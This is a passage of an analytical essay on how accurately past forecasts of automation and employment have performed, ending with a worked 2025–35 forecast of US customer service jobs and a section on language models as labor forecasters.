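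Blinder wrote that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move abroad. He and Alan Krueger later surveyed workers directly for *Alternative measures of offshorability* and again found that about 25 percent of jobs could move. They also found that whether a job could move had no systematic effect on wages or on the chance of a layoff.

The best-known number in this literature is Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US employment is at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine features of each job, such as how much originality or persuasion it needs. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability, and Frey and Osborne called anything above 70 percent high risk. That probability measures how confidently the model groups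 an occupation with those labeled automatable, not the chance that a worker in it will lose their job.

Frey and Osborne also wrote that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs machines would replace, since that would depend on wages, regulation and other things they left out. They later objected that people had taken the number to mean an employment apocalypse. David Deming instead wrote in Forked Lightning that they had "walked it back by 2019", by which time thousands of works had cited the paper. He added that the United States had 22 million more jobs 11 years after the paper.

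The defense describes the calculation accurately, but readers had some reason to expect job losses. Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs at risk could be automated within perhaps a decade or two, and that high-probability occupations were likely to be replaced by computers relatively soon. If the 47 percent describes only what machines could do, it is not a forecast of employment. Employment figures then cannot confirm or refute it, and it does not belong in an argument about how many people will work in 2035.

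Handel tested the stronger reading, that jobs would fall 47 percent over 20 years. At that rate, an occupation would shrink by about a quarter per decade. Only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and they had held 9 percent of jobs in 1999. He also looked at 27 occupations that writers on automation had used as examples. Earlier computers had little effect on ten of them, such as translators, truck drivers and fast food workers, so any effect of AI and robots should have been easier to see there. Employment in those ten grew 13.9 percent from 2008 to 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all jobs.

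Some of these writers had not checked how many people did the work. One said a tax program did the jobs of hundreds of thousands of tax preparers, but the occupation never had as many as 100,000 workers. Others said self-driving trucks threatened three million drivers, although only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks and some of those drove local routes, such as cement deliveries.

Ratings of this kind have done better at ranking jobs by growth. A 2021 OECD study by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez checked similar automation ratings against employment in 21 countries. Since 2012, employment had grown 6 percent in jobs at high risk of automation and 18 percent in jobs at low risk, and total employment had grown in every country. Ratings that identify the slower-growing jobs can still be useless for forecasting total employment, and the patent-based estimates of earlier technologies have the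 same weakness.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR) looked at retail jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated high risk. It found that several small occupations had shrunk between 2000 and 2014–16, but there were few signs of falling retail employment overall. The ratings look better by 2023, after a large fall in retail sales jobs, although online shopping probably caused more of that fall than the machines Frey and Osborne had in mind.

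### A model of the economy and a count of robots

Leontief, who had won the Nobel prize in economics, used input-output tables, which list how much labor and material each industry needs per unit of output. He and Duchin adjusted those amounts for computers and automatic machines spreading at different speeds, then calculated how many workers a given level of output would take. They found that with fast automation, producing the output expected in 2000 would take about 20 million fewer workers, or 11.7 percent fewer, than with 1980 technology.

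Employment grew from about 99 million to 137 million over those two decades, and unemployment in 2000 was 4.0 percent. The calculation holds output fixed, so this growth does not refute it. Output grew enough to need more workers anyway, as it once did in the textile mills.

The occupational forecasts are easier to check. Leontief and Duchin expected clerical workers to fall from 17.8 percent of workers in 1978 to 11.4 percent in 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about 14 percent, though the government had changed its occupational categories in between. They correctly predicted that offices would need relatively fewer clerks, but overestimated the speed of the decline because they assumed firms would adopt office computers faster than they did.

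In 1983, when the United States had about 7,000 industrial robots and many people expected robots to empty factories of workers, Hunt and Hunt estimated how fast companies would buy robots. They forecast 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990, which would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs at about two jobs per robot. They expected making, programming and maintaining robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs.

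The number of robots reached only about 40,000. Even the Hunts, who wrote partly to calm exaggerated fears, had expected faster adoption, though their low estimate was fairly close. At their ratio of two workers per robot, 40,000 robots would have replaced about 80,000 workers, too few to notice in national employment figures. Their forecast was useful because it separated the number of machines, which anyone could check later, from the jobs lost per machine.

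### The BLS benchmark

BLS has evaluated its own projections for decades. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, reviewed 50 years of them and concluded that they captured broad occupational trends fairly well but did not become more accurate as the methods improved. Veneri (1997) found that BLS correctly projected whether each of the nine major occupation groups would grow or decline up to 1995, but its figures were too low for six.

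BLS does much worse on total employment, mostly because of recessions and recoveries. *Employment by occupation* (2007) projected employment of 166.2 million in 2016, which was too high because of the Great Recession. For 2014–24, BLS projected growth of 6.5 percent, but employment grew 12.9 percent, so the projection was nearly 10 million jobs too low, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*.

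Errors of that size make the forecasts for 2035 hard to interpret. BLS projects that employment will grow 3.5 percent from 2025, while Metaculus participants expect it to fall 4 percent. In 2008–18, BLS overestimated growth by 3.5 percentage points. The same error now would leave employment in 2035 at its 2025 level, even if AI had no effect. If BLS is now overestimating growth by as much as it underestimated it in 2014–24, employment would fall 2.9 percent, close to the Metaculus forecast.

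BLS compares its occupational projections with a naive model in which each occupation keeps its share of employment. It adds up the errors in the projected shares across detailed occupations, ignoring whether they are too high or too low. The total was 19.6 percentage points for BLS, about 7 percent lower than the naive model's 21.1. BLS was closer for 475 occupations and the naive model for 345.

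BLS also reports that it correctly projected growth or decline 86 percent of the time in 2014–24, compared with 82 percent in 2004–14. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew between 2014 and 2024, so predicting growth for every group would have been right for 82 percent of them.

The results for office and administrative support matter most for AI. The naive model assumes no change, so its error of 2.07 points equals the decline in the group's share of employment. BLS's error was 1.44 points, so it predicted only about 0.6 points of the decline, less than a third. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri report in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* that, a generation earlier, BLS had also expected employers to use fewer typists but underestimated the drop.

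Handel's figures make it possible to compare BLS with a simple extension of the previous decade's growth. The table gives some of his occupations.

| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 (%) | BLS projection 2008–18 (%) | Actual 2008–18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3 | +22.2 | +49.4 |
| Loan officers | +49.0 | +10.1 | −3.5 |
| Fast food and counter workers | +35.1 | +13.7 | +29.7 |
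| Customer service representatives | +22.7 | +17.7 | +32.0 |
| Heavy truck drivers | −0.5 | +12.9 | +8.9 |
| Reporters and news analysts | −19.6 | −6.3 | −28.3 |
| Computer programmers | −30.4 | −2.9 | −41.3 |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9 | +8.1 | −20.5 |
| Telemarketers | −36.6 | −11.1 | −50.9 |

BLS projections and forecasts made by extending the old trend were each closer for 13 of the 26 occupations with complete data. BLS typically missed by about 13 percentage points and the trend by 11, but the trend had a larger average error (19 points against 15) because of a few very large misses. BLS correctly projected growth or decline for 16 occupations, compared with the 14 that a forecast of growth for all 26 would have gotten right.

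BLS projections were closer than the previous decade's trend for all four occupations that had grown by more than 40 percent, because BLS expected their growth to slow. It also expected steep declines to slow, but they mostly didn't, so the trend was much closer for reporters, programmers, ticket agents and telemarketers. A forecaster who sees an exposed occupation already shrinking quickly should hesitate to assume that the decline will ease.

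This comparison is rough because the figures for 1999–2009 leave out self-employed people, the two periods overlap by a year, and BLS has since changed its categories and which jobs it counts. Automation was also not the main cause of every decline, as BLS attributes most of the fall in telemarketing jobs to do-not-call lists and caller ID.

BLS projected growth of 7.8 percent for the 26 occupations combined, and actual growth was 7.5 percent. But it underestimated growth by 5 percentage points for the ten occupations little touched by earlier computers and overestimated it by 4 points for the rest, and these errors largely canceled out in the total.

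BLS says its assumption of steady technological change has generally held up, partly because employers take time to adopt new tools. If AI speeds up that change, BLS is likely to underestimate the decline in office jobs by more than it has in the past.

### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

Researchers have also scored large collections of forecasts that are not about jobs. Carie Mullins and colleagues started doing this with a project for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess.

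*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts predicted the most events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when they would happen. Experts' weakness on timing is a serious problem for employment forecasts, because workers can adjust to a slow change more easily than to a fast one.

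Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, then checked forecasts made at least ten years ahead, this time including economics and population. She counted a forecast as a hit if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1980 for 2000 counted as a hit if the event happened between 1994 and 2006. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35 percent) were hits. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

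| Forecasts | Number checked | Hits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **By method** | | |
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48 |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41 |
| Models | 109 | 38 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16 |
| **By horizon** | | |
| 10 years | 47 | 34 |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33 |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36 |
| **By subject (selected)** | | |
| Population | 135 | 41 |
| Technology | 128 | 37 |
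| Economy | 91 | 18 |

The ranking by method is much weaker evidence than it looks. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts come from one RAND report of 1964, an early Delphi study, so the experts' 16 percent hit rate is mostly that of a single panel. Some of the report's items were also confusing. One predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. At the top of the ranking, 28 of the 80 quantitative trend forecasts come from a NASA document about space, where NASA's own plans affect the outcome. Without that document, quantitative trend forecasts were right 37 percent of the time, about the same as models.

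The low score for economic forecasts seems more solid. Mullins suggests that the methods may partly explain it, since about half of these forecasts came from scenarios. But if each method had done as well on the economy as it did overall, the hit rate would have been about 35 percent instead of 18. Her sources include an earlier world model by Leontief and colleagues, which had 4 hits in 16 forecasts.

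Mullins found no difference in accuracy between horizons, but all her forecasts were for at least ten years ahead, so this does not contradict Fye and colleagues. Accuracy may fall over the first several years and then level off. Tetlock, who ran a long study of political and economic experts, has said their accuracy declined toward chance by five years out. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found a smaller drop in his figures than that description suggests.

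Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the 2018 study, warns against drawing major conclusions from it. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that an event would first happen around a certain year, which produces odd results for quantities. If someone predicts that employment will be 10 percent higher in 20 years, and it is 9 percent higher then and never reaches 10, the forecast counts as a miss even though it was nearly right. The researchers also compared success rates with a "random guess" that Open Philanthropy found unconvincing, because there is no obvious way to guess randomly about most of these events.

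Forecasts about computers have done better than most. Fye and colleagues found this for computers and robots. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications.

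People who worried about computers and jobs were often right about what the machines could do but wrong about how many workers employers would then need. The 1964 memorandum foresaw machines that would take over more and more work, and Hinton was largely right about what AI could do with scans. AI's capabilities may be harder to predict than those of earlier computers, since forecasters have recently underestimated its progress on benchmarks, but predictions of how capabilities will affect employment have a much worse record than predictions of the capabilities themselves.

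### Famous failures, vague claims and false alarms

The forecasts in the first table are a biased sample because people remember dramatic claims. Gartner's one-in-three forecast is still easy to find, while the 1966 commission that correctly blamed unemployment on weak demand is obscure. Individual forecasters are also remembered selectively. The programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists and found Michio Kaku right 3 percent of the time and Ray Kurzweil 7 percent. Futurists become well known for vivid predictions, so those rates are little evidence of how accurate a labor economist or a careful panel would be. BLS avoids this bias by scoring every forecast in a fixed series.

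Failed forecasts are easier to overlook when they were reassuring than when they were alarming. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of ticket agents to grow 8 percent from 2008 to 2018, but it fell by a fifth. The error drew little press attention, although a student who trained for the job because of the projection had more reason to complain than someone who read that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation and kept working.

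Many other forecasts are never scored. Open Philanthropy quotes a forecast from the 1964 RAND report that automation would advance from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Depending on the definitions, that was true in 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion, or still false in 2010. Mullins could verify the outcomes of only 57 percent of the forecasts she judged specific enough to check. Forecasts with clear wording and good data may also have been easier to make.

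Some forecasts of AI's effect on jobs can't be scored. "AI could automate half of tasks" has no date, and no agency measures the quantity in "AI will displace 85 million jobs." A forecast can be scored only if it gives a number or probability for a published statistic in a given year. Forecasting the intermediate steps, as Hunt and Hunt did with robots, also helps because readers can then see which assumption was wrong if the forecast misses.

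The failed warnings in the table do not show that warnings about AI are wrong too. In the Washington Times, the former labor official Thomas Beck argues that history refutes them. But if people warn of mass unemployment in every generation, whether or not there is any danger, a new warning is only weak evidence either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment. Suppose also that people would certainly warn about it if it were coming, and would warn 90 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing the warnings should raise the estimate to about 5.5 percent, and the failure of similar warnings in 1964 is no reason to lower it to zero.

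The mild effects of earlier machines on employment support a low starting estimate for AI, to the extent that AI resembles them. The AI tools of the 2010s also caused worries like today's and no widespread loss of jobs, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, but they were much weaker than current AI. Translators were a common example of workers thought to be at risk, yet their number grew by half between 2008 and 2018 while machine translation improved dramatically. Since the arrival of generative AI, demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation has fallen by 20 to 50 percent on online freelance platforms, according to the same review. Those platforms are a small part of the market, but the fall would have surprised anyone who had dismissed the worry about translators in 2018 because it had not yet come true.

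## A worked forecast for customer service jobs

Customer service representatives answer questions, take orders and handle complaints, mostly by phone, email or chat. AI can now do much of this work, so the occupation is useful for trying the methods together. The forecast is for the percentage change in the number of these jobs in the US between 2025 and 2035.

This forecast is an illustration. The author chose the analogies and rated their similarity, but a proper exercise would ask at least five experts to do this. Anyone who disagrees with a rating can change it and redo the arithmetic.

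### The occupation today

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* puts employment at 2,666,000 in 2025 and projects 2,524,100 for 2035, a fall of 5.3 percent. The bureau expects websites, apps and automated systems to take over simple requests, especially in retail, while some companies keep their own staff for complicated ones such as refunds. It also projects 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

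The projected fall is 141,800 jobs over ten years, but the occupation lost about 148,000 between 2024 and 2025 alone. In its previous round of projections, reproduced on the *Customer Service Representatives* page of the careers site Trade Colleges, BLS counted 2,814,000 representatives in 2024 and projected 2,660,300 for 2034. The 2025 count is only 5,700 above that projection.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate survey of employers, which leaves out self-employed people, also shows a recent decline. The figures come from the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, Trade Colleges for 2024, and the pay-data site Wagedex for 2025.

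| Survey date | Customer service representatives | Change on previous year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | 2,067,700 | n/a |
| May 2023 | 2,858,710 | n/a |
| May 2024 | 2,725,930 | −4.6 |
| May 2025 | 2,595,750 | −4.8 |

If the decline continued at the average pace of the last two years, employment would be 38 percent lower after ten years. BLS instead expects the decline to slow to about half a percent a year. In its 2008–18 projections, BLS also expected steep declines to ease, but they mostly did not.

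Two years are a short record, though, and BLS warns against using this survey to measure trends. Data USA's *Customer service representatives*, which draws on Census Bureau data, shows the number of representatives growing 23 percent between 2014 and 2024, to about 3 million. It lists restaurants as the most common employer, while BLS lists retailers and insurers, so the two sources probably count different people.

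Global call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any of the previous 62. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing.

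The Philippines is an exception. Its contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The wider outsourcing industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but even that would mean growth of about 4 percent a year.

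AI may contribute to both Philippine job growth and the American decline. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that companies can trade labor between countries more easily when language is less of a barrier. Some of the American loss may therefore be offshoring. But even if every new Philippine job in 2025 had replaced an American one, that would explain only about 40 percent of the 148,000 jobs lost in the United States.

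### Four analogies

Each analogy needs an outcome over about ten years, to match the target. The cases below cover periods when customers were switching to a new way of getting a service. The number of bank tellers fell from nearly 600,000 in 2010 to 339,200 in 2025. Because that is a 15-year period, the table uses the equivalent ten-year fall of 32 percent, since (339,200 / 600,000)^(10/15) is 0.68.

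| Case | Change (%) | Main similarity | Main difference | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation and ticket agents, 1999–2009 | −36 | Callers began serving themselves online | Requests were simpler, and airlines were in trouble after 2001 | 7 |
| Bank tellers, ten-year rate since 2010 | −32 | Apps replaced routine requests | Many losses came from closing branches | 6 |
| Customer service representatives, 2008–18 | +32 | Same occupation, also facing automation | Phone menus and websites could not hold a conversation | 5 |
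| Telephone operators, about 1950–60 | −27 | Machines took over handling calls | Operators connected calls but did not solve problems | 4 |

Green and Armstrong's rule predicts the same outcome as in the most similar case. Here that case is ticket agents, so the forecast is a 36 percent decline, to about 1.7 million jobs in 2035.

The average weighted by similarity is

(7 × −36 + 6 × −32 + 5 × 32 + 4 × −27) / (7 + 6 + 5 + 4) = −392 / 22 = −17.8 percent,

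or about 2.2 million jobs. The closest-case rule did better in the conflict experiment, but averaging did better in the sales test, where the outcome was a number, as it is here. The weighted average therefore goes into the combined forecast.

Customer service's own history is the hardest case to rate. The occupation grew by almost a third between 2008 and 2018, even though companies had good reason to push callers toward websites and phone menus, and many did. Someone who thinks AI chatbots are just better phone menus should rate this case 9 or 10, but anyone who thinks people kept these jobs because they could talk to customers should rate it much lower, since AI can now do that too.

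### A base rate

A reference class needs a rule for membership. Here the class is occupations in which software or self-service had taken over a substantial part of the work by the start of a decade that began between 2004 and 2010. Five of the occupations already discussed fit:

- photographic process workers, −67 percent (2004–14)
- bank tellers, −32 percent (ten-year rate since 2010)
- reservation and ticket agents, −21 percent (2008–18)
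- loan officers, −4 percent (2008–18), whose decisions credit-scoring software had partly automated
- customer service representatives, +32 percent (2008–18)

The median change is −21 percent. Two of the five lost more than a quarter of their jobs, so Laplace's rule gives a 3/7, or 43 percent, chance of a loss that large. Only about 15 percent of all occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018.

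Five cases are far fewer than the 20 to 30 that Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend, and they are occupations that people already write about. The class also excludes telemarketers (−51 percent) and computer programmers (−41 percent), because BLS mostly attributed their decline to do-not-call lists and offshoring. A forecaster in 2008 would not have had the hindsight to exclude them. Including both would lower the median to −32 percent.

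Three of the five occupations are also among the analogies, so the two methods are not independent. If ticket agents are a misleading comparison, both forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

### Expert forecasts

BLS analysts arrived at the projection of −5.3 percent by adjusting past trends. BLS explained in August that AI could raise productivity by different amounts in different industries, but that it has no data to estimate those differences, so it keeps to the historical pace. Arizona State University's careers page *Customer Service Representatives* shows almost no change from 2025 to 2035. The combined forecast leaves it out because the page states no method, which makes it hard to weight.

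Metaculus has no question about customer service jobs. Its closest question is about services sales representatives, who sell things like advertising and insurance. On December 5, 2026, the median forecast was that their employment would be 8.8 percent lower in 2035 than in 2025, and the middle half of the probability ran from a 27.2 percent fall to a 3.1 percent rise.

Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as services sales representatives* is an imperfect substitute for a question about customer service jobs. Participants cited AI taking over routine sales, which would apply to customer service too. But they also mentioned that insurance buyers may value a human seller, and that the number of services sales representatives rose 3.5 percent from 2024 to 2025. Customer service employment was falling by about 5 percent at the time, so a question about it would probably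 have a lower median.

### Combining the forecasts

There are now four forecasts:

| Source | Change, 2025–35 (%) |
|---|---|
| Heavily automated occupations (median) | −20.5 |
| Analogies (weighted average) | −17.8 |
| Metaculus, for services sales representatives | −8.8 |
| BLS | −5.3 |

The median of the four forecasts is the average of the middle two, (−17.8 − 8.8) / 2, or −13.3 percent. That would leave about 2.3 million jobs in 2035, about 355,000 fewer than in 2025. Two of the forecasts are based on past cases and two on forecasters' judgment, so neither kind is in the majority.

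The benefit of combining forecasts depends on how closely their errors are related. If *k* forecasts have errors of the same typical size *σ* and an average correlation *ρ* between those errors, the typical error of their average is

*σ* × √((1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*) / *k*).

If four independent forecasts are each typically off by 20 points, their average is typically off by 10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 16 points, and at 0.8 it is off by 18. The forecasts here share cases and all rely on evidence from before advanced AI, so the correlation is probably high and the gain from averaging small. Combining them still takes almost no extra work, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

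The average of the four forecasts is −13.1 percent, almost the same as the median. The two differ more when one forecast is extreme. If the forecast from analogies had been +32 percent, the average would have been −0.7 percent and the median −7.0 percent. The median is the safer choice here because there are so few forecasts and one of them depends on somebody's ratings.

Cooke and colleagues found that combining experts' whole probability distributions was more accurate than averaging their medians, but combining distributions is not possible here because BLS does not publish one.

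A 2025 study cited by The Straits Times provides a rough check that doesn't use any of these forecasts. In the study, an AI assistant helped customer support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. If the number of issues stayed the same, companies would need 87 percent of the workers (1 / 1.15), a fall of 13 percent. The close match with the combined forecast is a coincidence, since the study measured an assistant and not an AI that answers calls alone.

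*Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of calls is close to fixed, because people do not phone their bank more often when calls cost the bank less. It estimates that a call handled by a person costs $2 to $10 and that one handled by an AI agent will cost pennies. It says companies have not already switched because some that dismissed their human agents soon rehired them and because customers strongly prefer to deal with people. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies, adds in *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* that many contact centers cannot automate work where a mistake would create legal or financial liability.

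### Widening the interval

Past forecast errors are a better guide to the width of the interval than the forecaster's confidence, which would almost certainly make it too narrow. The 90 percent ranges that Nikolopoulos and colleagues collected contained the answer less than 40 percent of the time.

For the 26 occupations in Handel's data, BLS's ten-year projections typically missed by about 13 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80 percent interval is 1.9 times as wide as one that contains half the outcomes. It therefore extends 25 points either side of the −13 percent forecast, from −38 to +12 percent. Four of the 26 occupations (15 percent), all in the earlier table, had errors larger than 25 points. The curve implies 20 percent, so it does not seem too narrow, at least for that decade.

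The Metaculus forecast is more uncertain and is skewed toward large losses. Its lower quartile is 18.4 points below the median, and its upper quartile is 11.9 points above. Multiplying both distances by the same factor of 1.9 gives an 80 percent interval of −44 to +14 percent.

Taking the outer end on each side and rounding outward gives an 80 percent interval of −45 to +15 percent, or 1.5 to 3.1 million jobs. The interval includes the BLS projection, no change, and a continuation of the recent decline. It excludes a repeat of 2008–18 and a collapse like that of photographic process workers.

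A bell curve with that spread, centered on −13 percent, gives about a 70 percent chance that employment will be lower in 2035 than in 2025 and about a 30 percent chance that it will be more than a quarter lower. The second figure is between the 15 percent for all occupations and the 43 percent for the heavily automated class. Both probabilities depend on the assumption that forecasters' errors in the AI era will be about as large as their earlier ones.

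### What changes the answer

The table shows what happens to the combined forecast when one choice changes and everything else stays the same.

| Change | Analogy forecast (%) | Combined forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −13 |
| Use only the most similar analogy | −36 | −15 |
| Rate customer service's own history 8 instead of 5 | −12 | −10 |
| Rate it 8 and use only the most similar analogy | +32 | −7 |
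| Leave its own history out of the analogies and the class | −32 | −17 |
| Replace telephone operators with telemarketers | −22 | −15 |
| Add telemarketers and programmers to the class | −18 | −13 |
| Suppose Metaculus participants expected −25 percent for customer service | −18 | −19 |
| Add the recent trend (−38 percent) as a fifth forecast | −18 | −18 |

Every version predicts a decline, but they range from 7 to 19 percent, or from about 190,000 to 510,000 jobs.

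The weighted average is most sensitive to the rating given to customer service's own history. Raising a case's rating by one point moves the average by the difference between that case's outcome and the average, divided by the new sum of the ratings. This is (32 + 17.8) / 23, or 2.2 points upward, for customer service's own history and 0.8 points downward for ticket agents. Ratings matter much less for cases with outcomes close to the average, so an administrator with limited time should have experts debate the rating of the case furthest from it.

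The closest-case rule is fragile for the same reason. If one person changed one rating from 5 to 8, the forecast would go from −36 percent to +32 percent. In the conflict experiment, each expert's most similar case produced a separate forecast, so no single rating could determine the result.

The Metaculus forecast has the most influence of the four, because it is one of the two in the middle and the figure for customer service would probably be lower. The median therefore depends heavily on a question about a different occupation. BLS could change its projection to anything above −8.8 percent without affecting the median. A Metaculus question on customer service representatives would improve the median forecast more than further work on the ratings, and it would be easy to write because BLS publishes the count every year.

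None of these changes accounts for new laws. The Straits Times mentions a bipartisan bill to keep call centers in America and proposals by the US telecommunications regulator to bring call center work back. Either could raise US employment even if AI reduced it worldwide.

### Could a language model do the forecasting?

A language model could list analogies, rate them or forecast the number directly, and it would be much cheaper than a panel of experts, but there is little evidence on how accurate it would be. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 a short history of job postings in 55 sectors on the website Indeed and asked them to continue it through 2024 and 2025. They compared the results with a moving average, which forecasts that the future will equal the mean of the last three observations.

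The moving average was more accurate than the best model on quarterly data. Its mean squared error was 526, against 1,206 for the model, which corresponds to typical errors of roughly 23 and 35 points on an index of postings. On yearly data the best model was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 656 against 1,525 for the moving average. But a three-year average is easy to beat when postings are falling from a peak, as they were after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. Osborn and colleagues do not report how a forecast of no change would have done.

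The models' accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked for growth multipliers instead of values, a few absurd answers raised GPT-4o-mini's mean squared error on quarterly data to about 2 × 10²⁹. On yearly postings, the models did best when told to answer as a human resources manager, and worse as an AI specialist or an economist. Reporting only the best result from several prompts would therefore overstate the models' accuracy.

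These models date from 2024, and AI systems have since become about as good as the best people at general short-term forecasting questions, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Job postings also measure hiring rather than employment. An employer can stop advertising for customer service staff and take years to shrink the team.

Testing newer models on old data is difficult because their training data may include the outcomes. Osborn and colleagues ran a second test on the World Economic Forum's figures for AI-related jobs, and the models had lower errors on the longer forecast, from 2020 to 2024, than on the one for 2023 and 2024. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between the longer period and the models' training data. A model asked today to forecast bank tellers from 2010 would have the same advantage, so such a forecast cannot test the methods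 in this example.

Lee's proposed solution is to run shared competitions in which teams forecast the same outcomes, such as employment in each occupation, from the same data. Labor market specialists would choose the questions. As the figures came out, organizers would score each forecast repeatedly at different horizons, using measures such as the Brier score that penalize overconfidence, and break the results down by occupation and region. Teams could enter forecasts made with structured analogies, reference classes, expert panels or language models.

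Lee also describes using language models to simulate workers and firms instead of to make forecasts. One study simulated the labor force participation of 8.4 million people in New York City and checked the totals against official statistics. A simulation can explore conditions that have never occurred, which no reference class can do. But Lee warns that simulated people may behave like the model instead of like the population, and that results probably depend on how researchers write the prompts.

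Customer service would make a good first question for a competition because the forecasts already differ. The employer survey estimated that there were 2,595,750 representatives in May 2025. From that base, the BLS projection implies about 2.58 million in May 2026, the combined forecast 2.56 million and the recent trend 2.47 million. The survey's sampling error is around 13,000, so the May 2026 estimate, which should come out in spring 2027, could distinguish the trend from the other two forecasts. Distinguishing the BLS projection from the combined forecast will take several more years.
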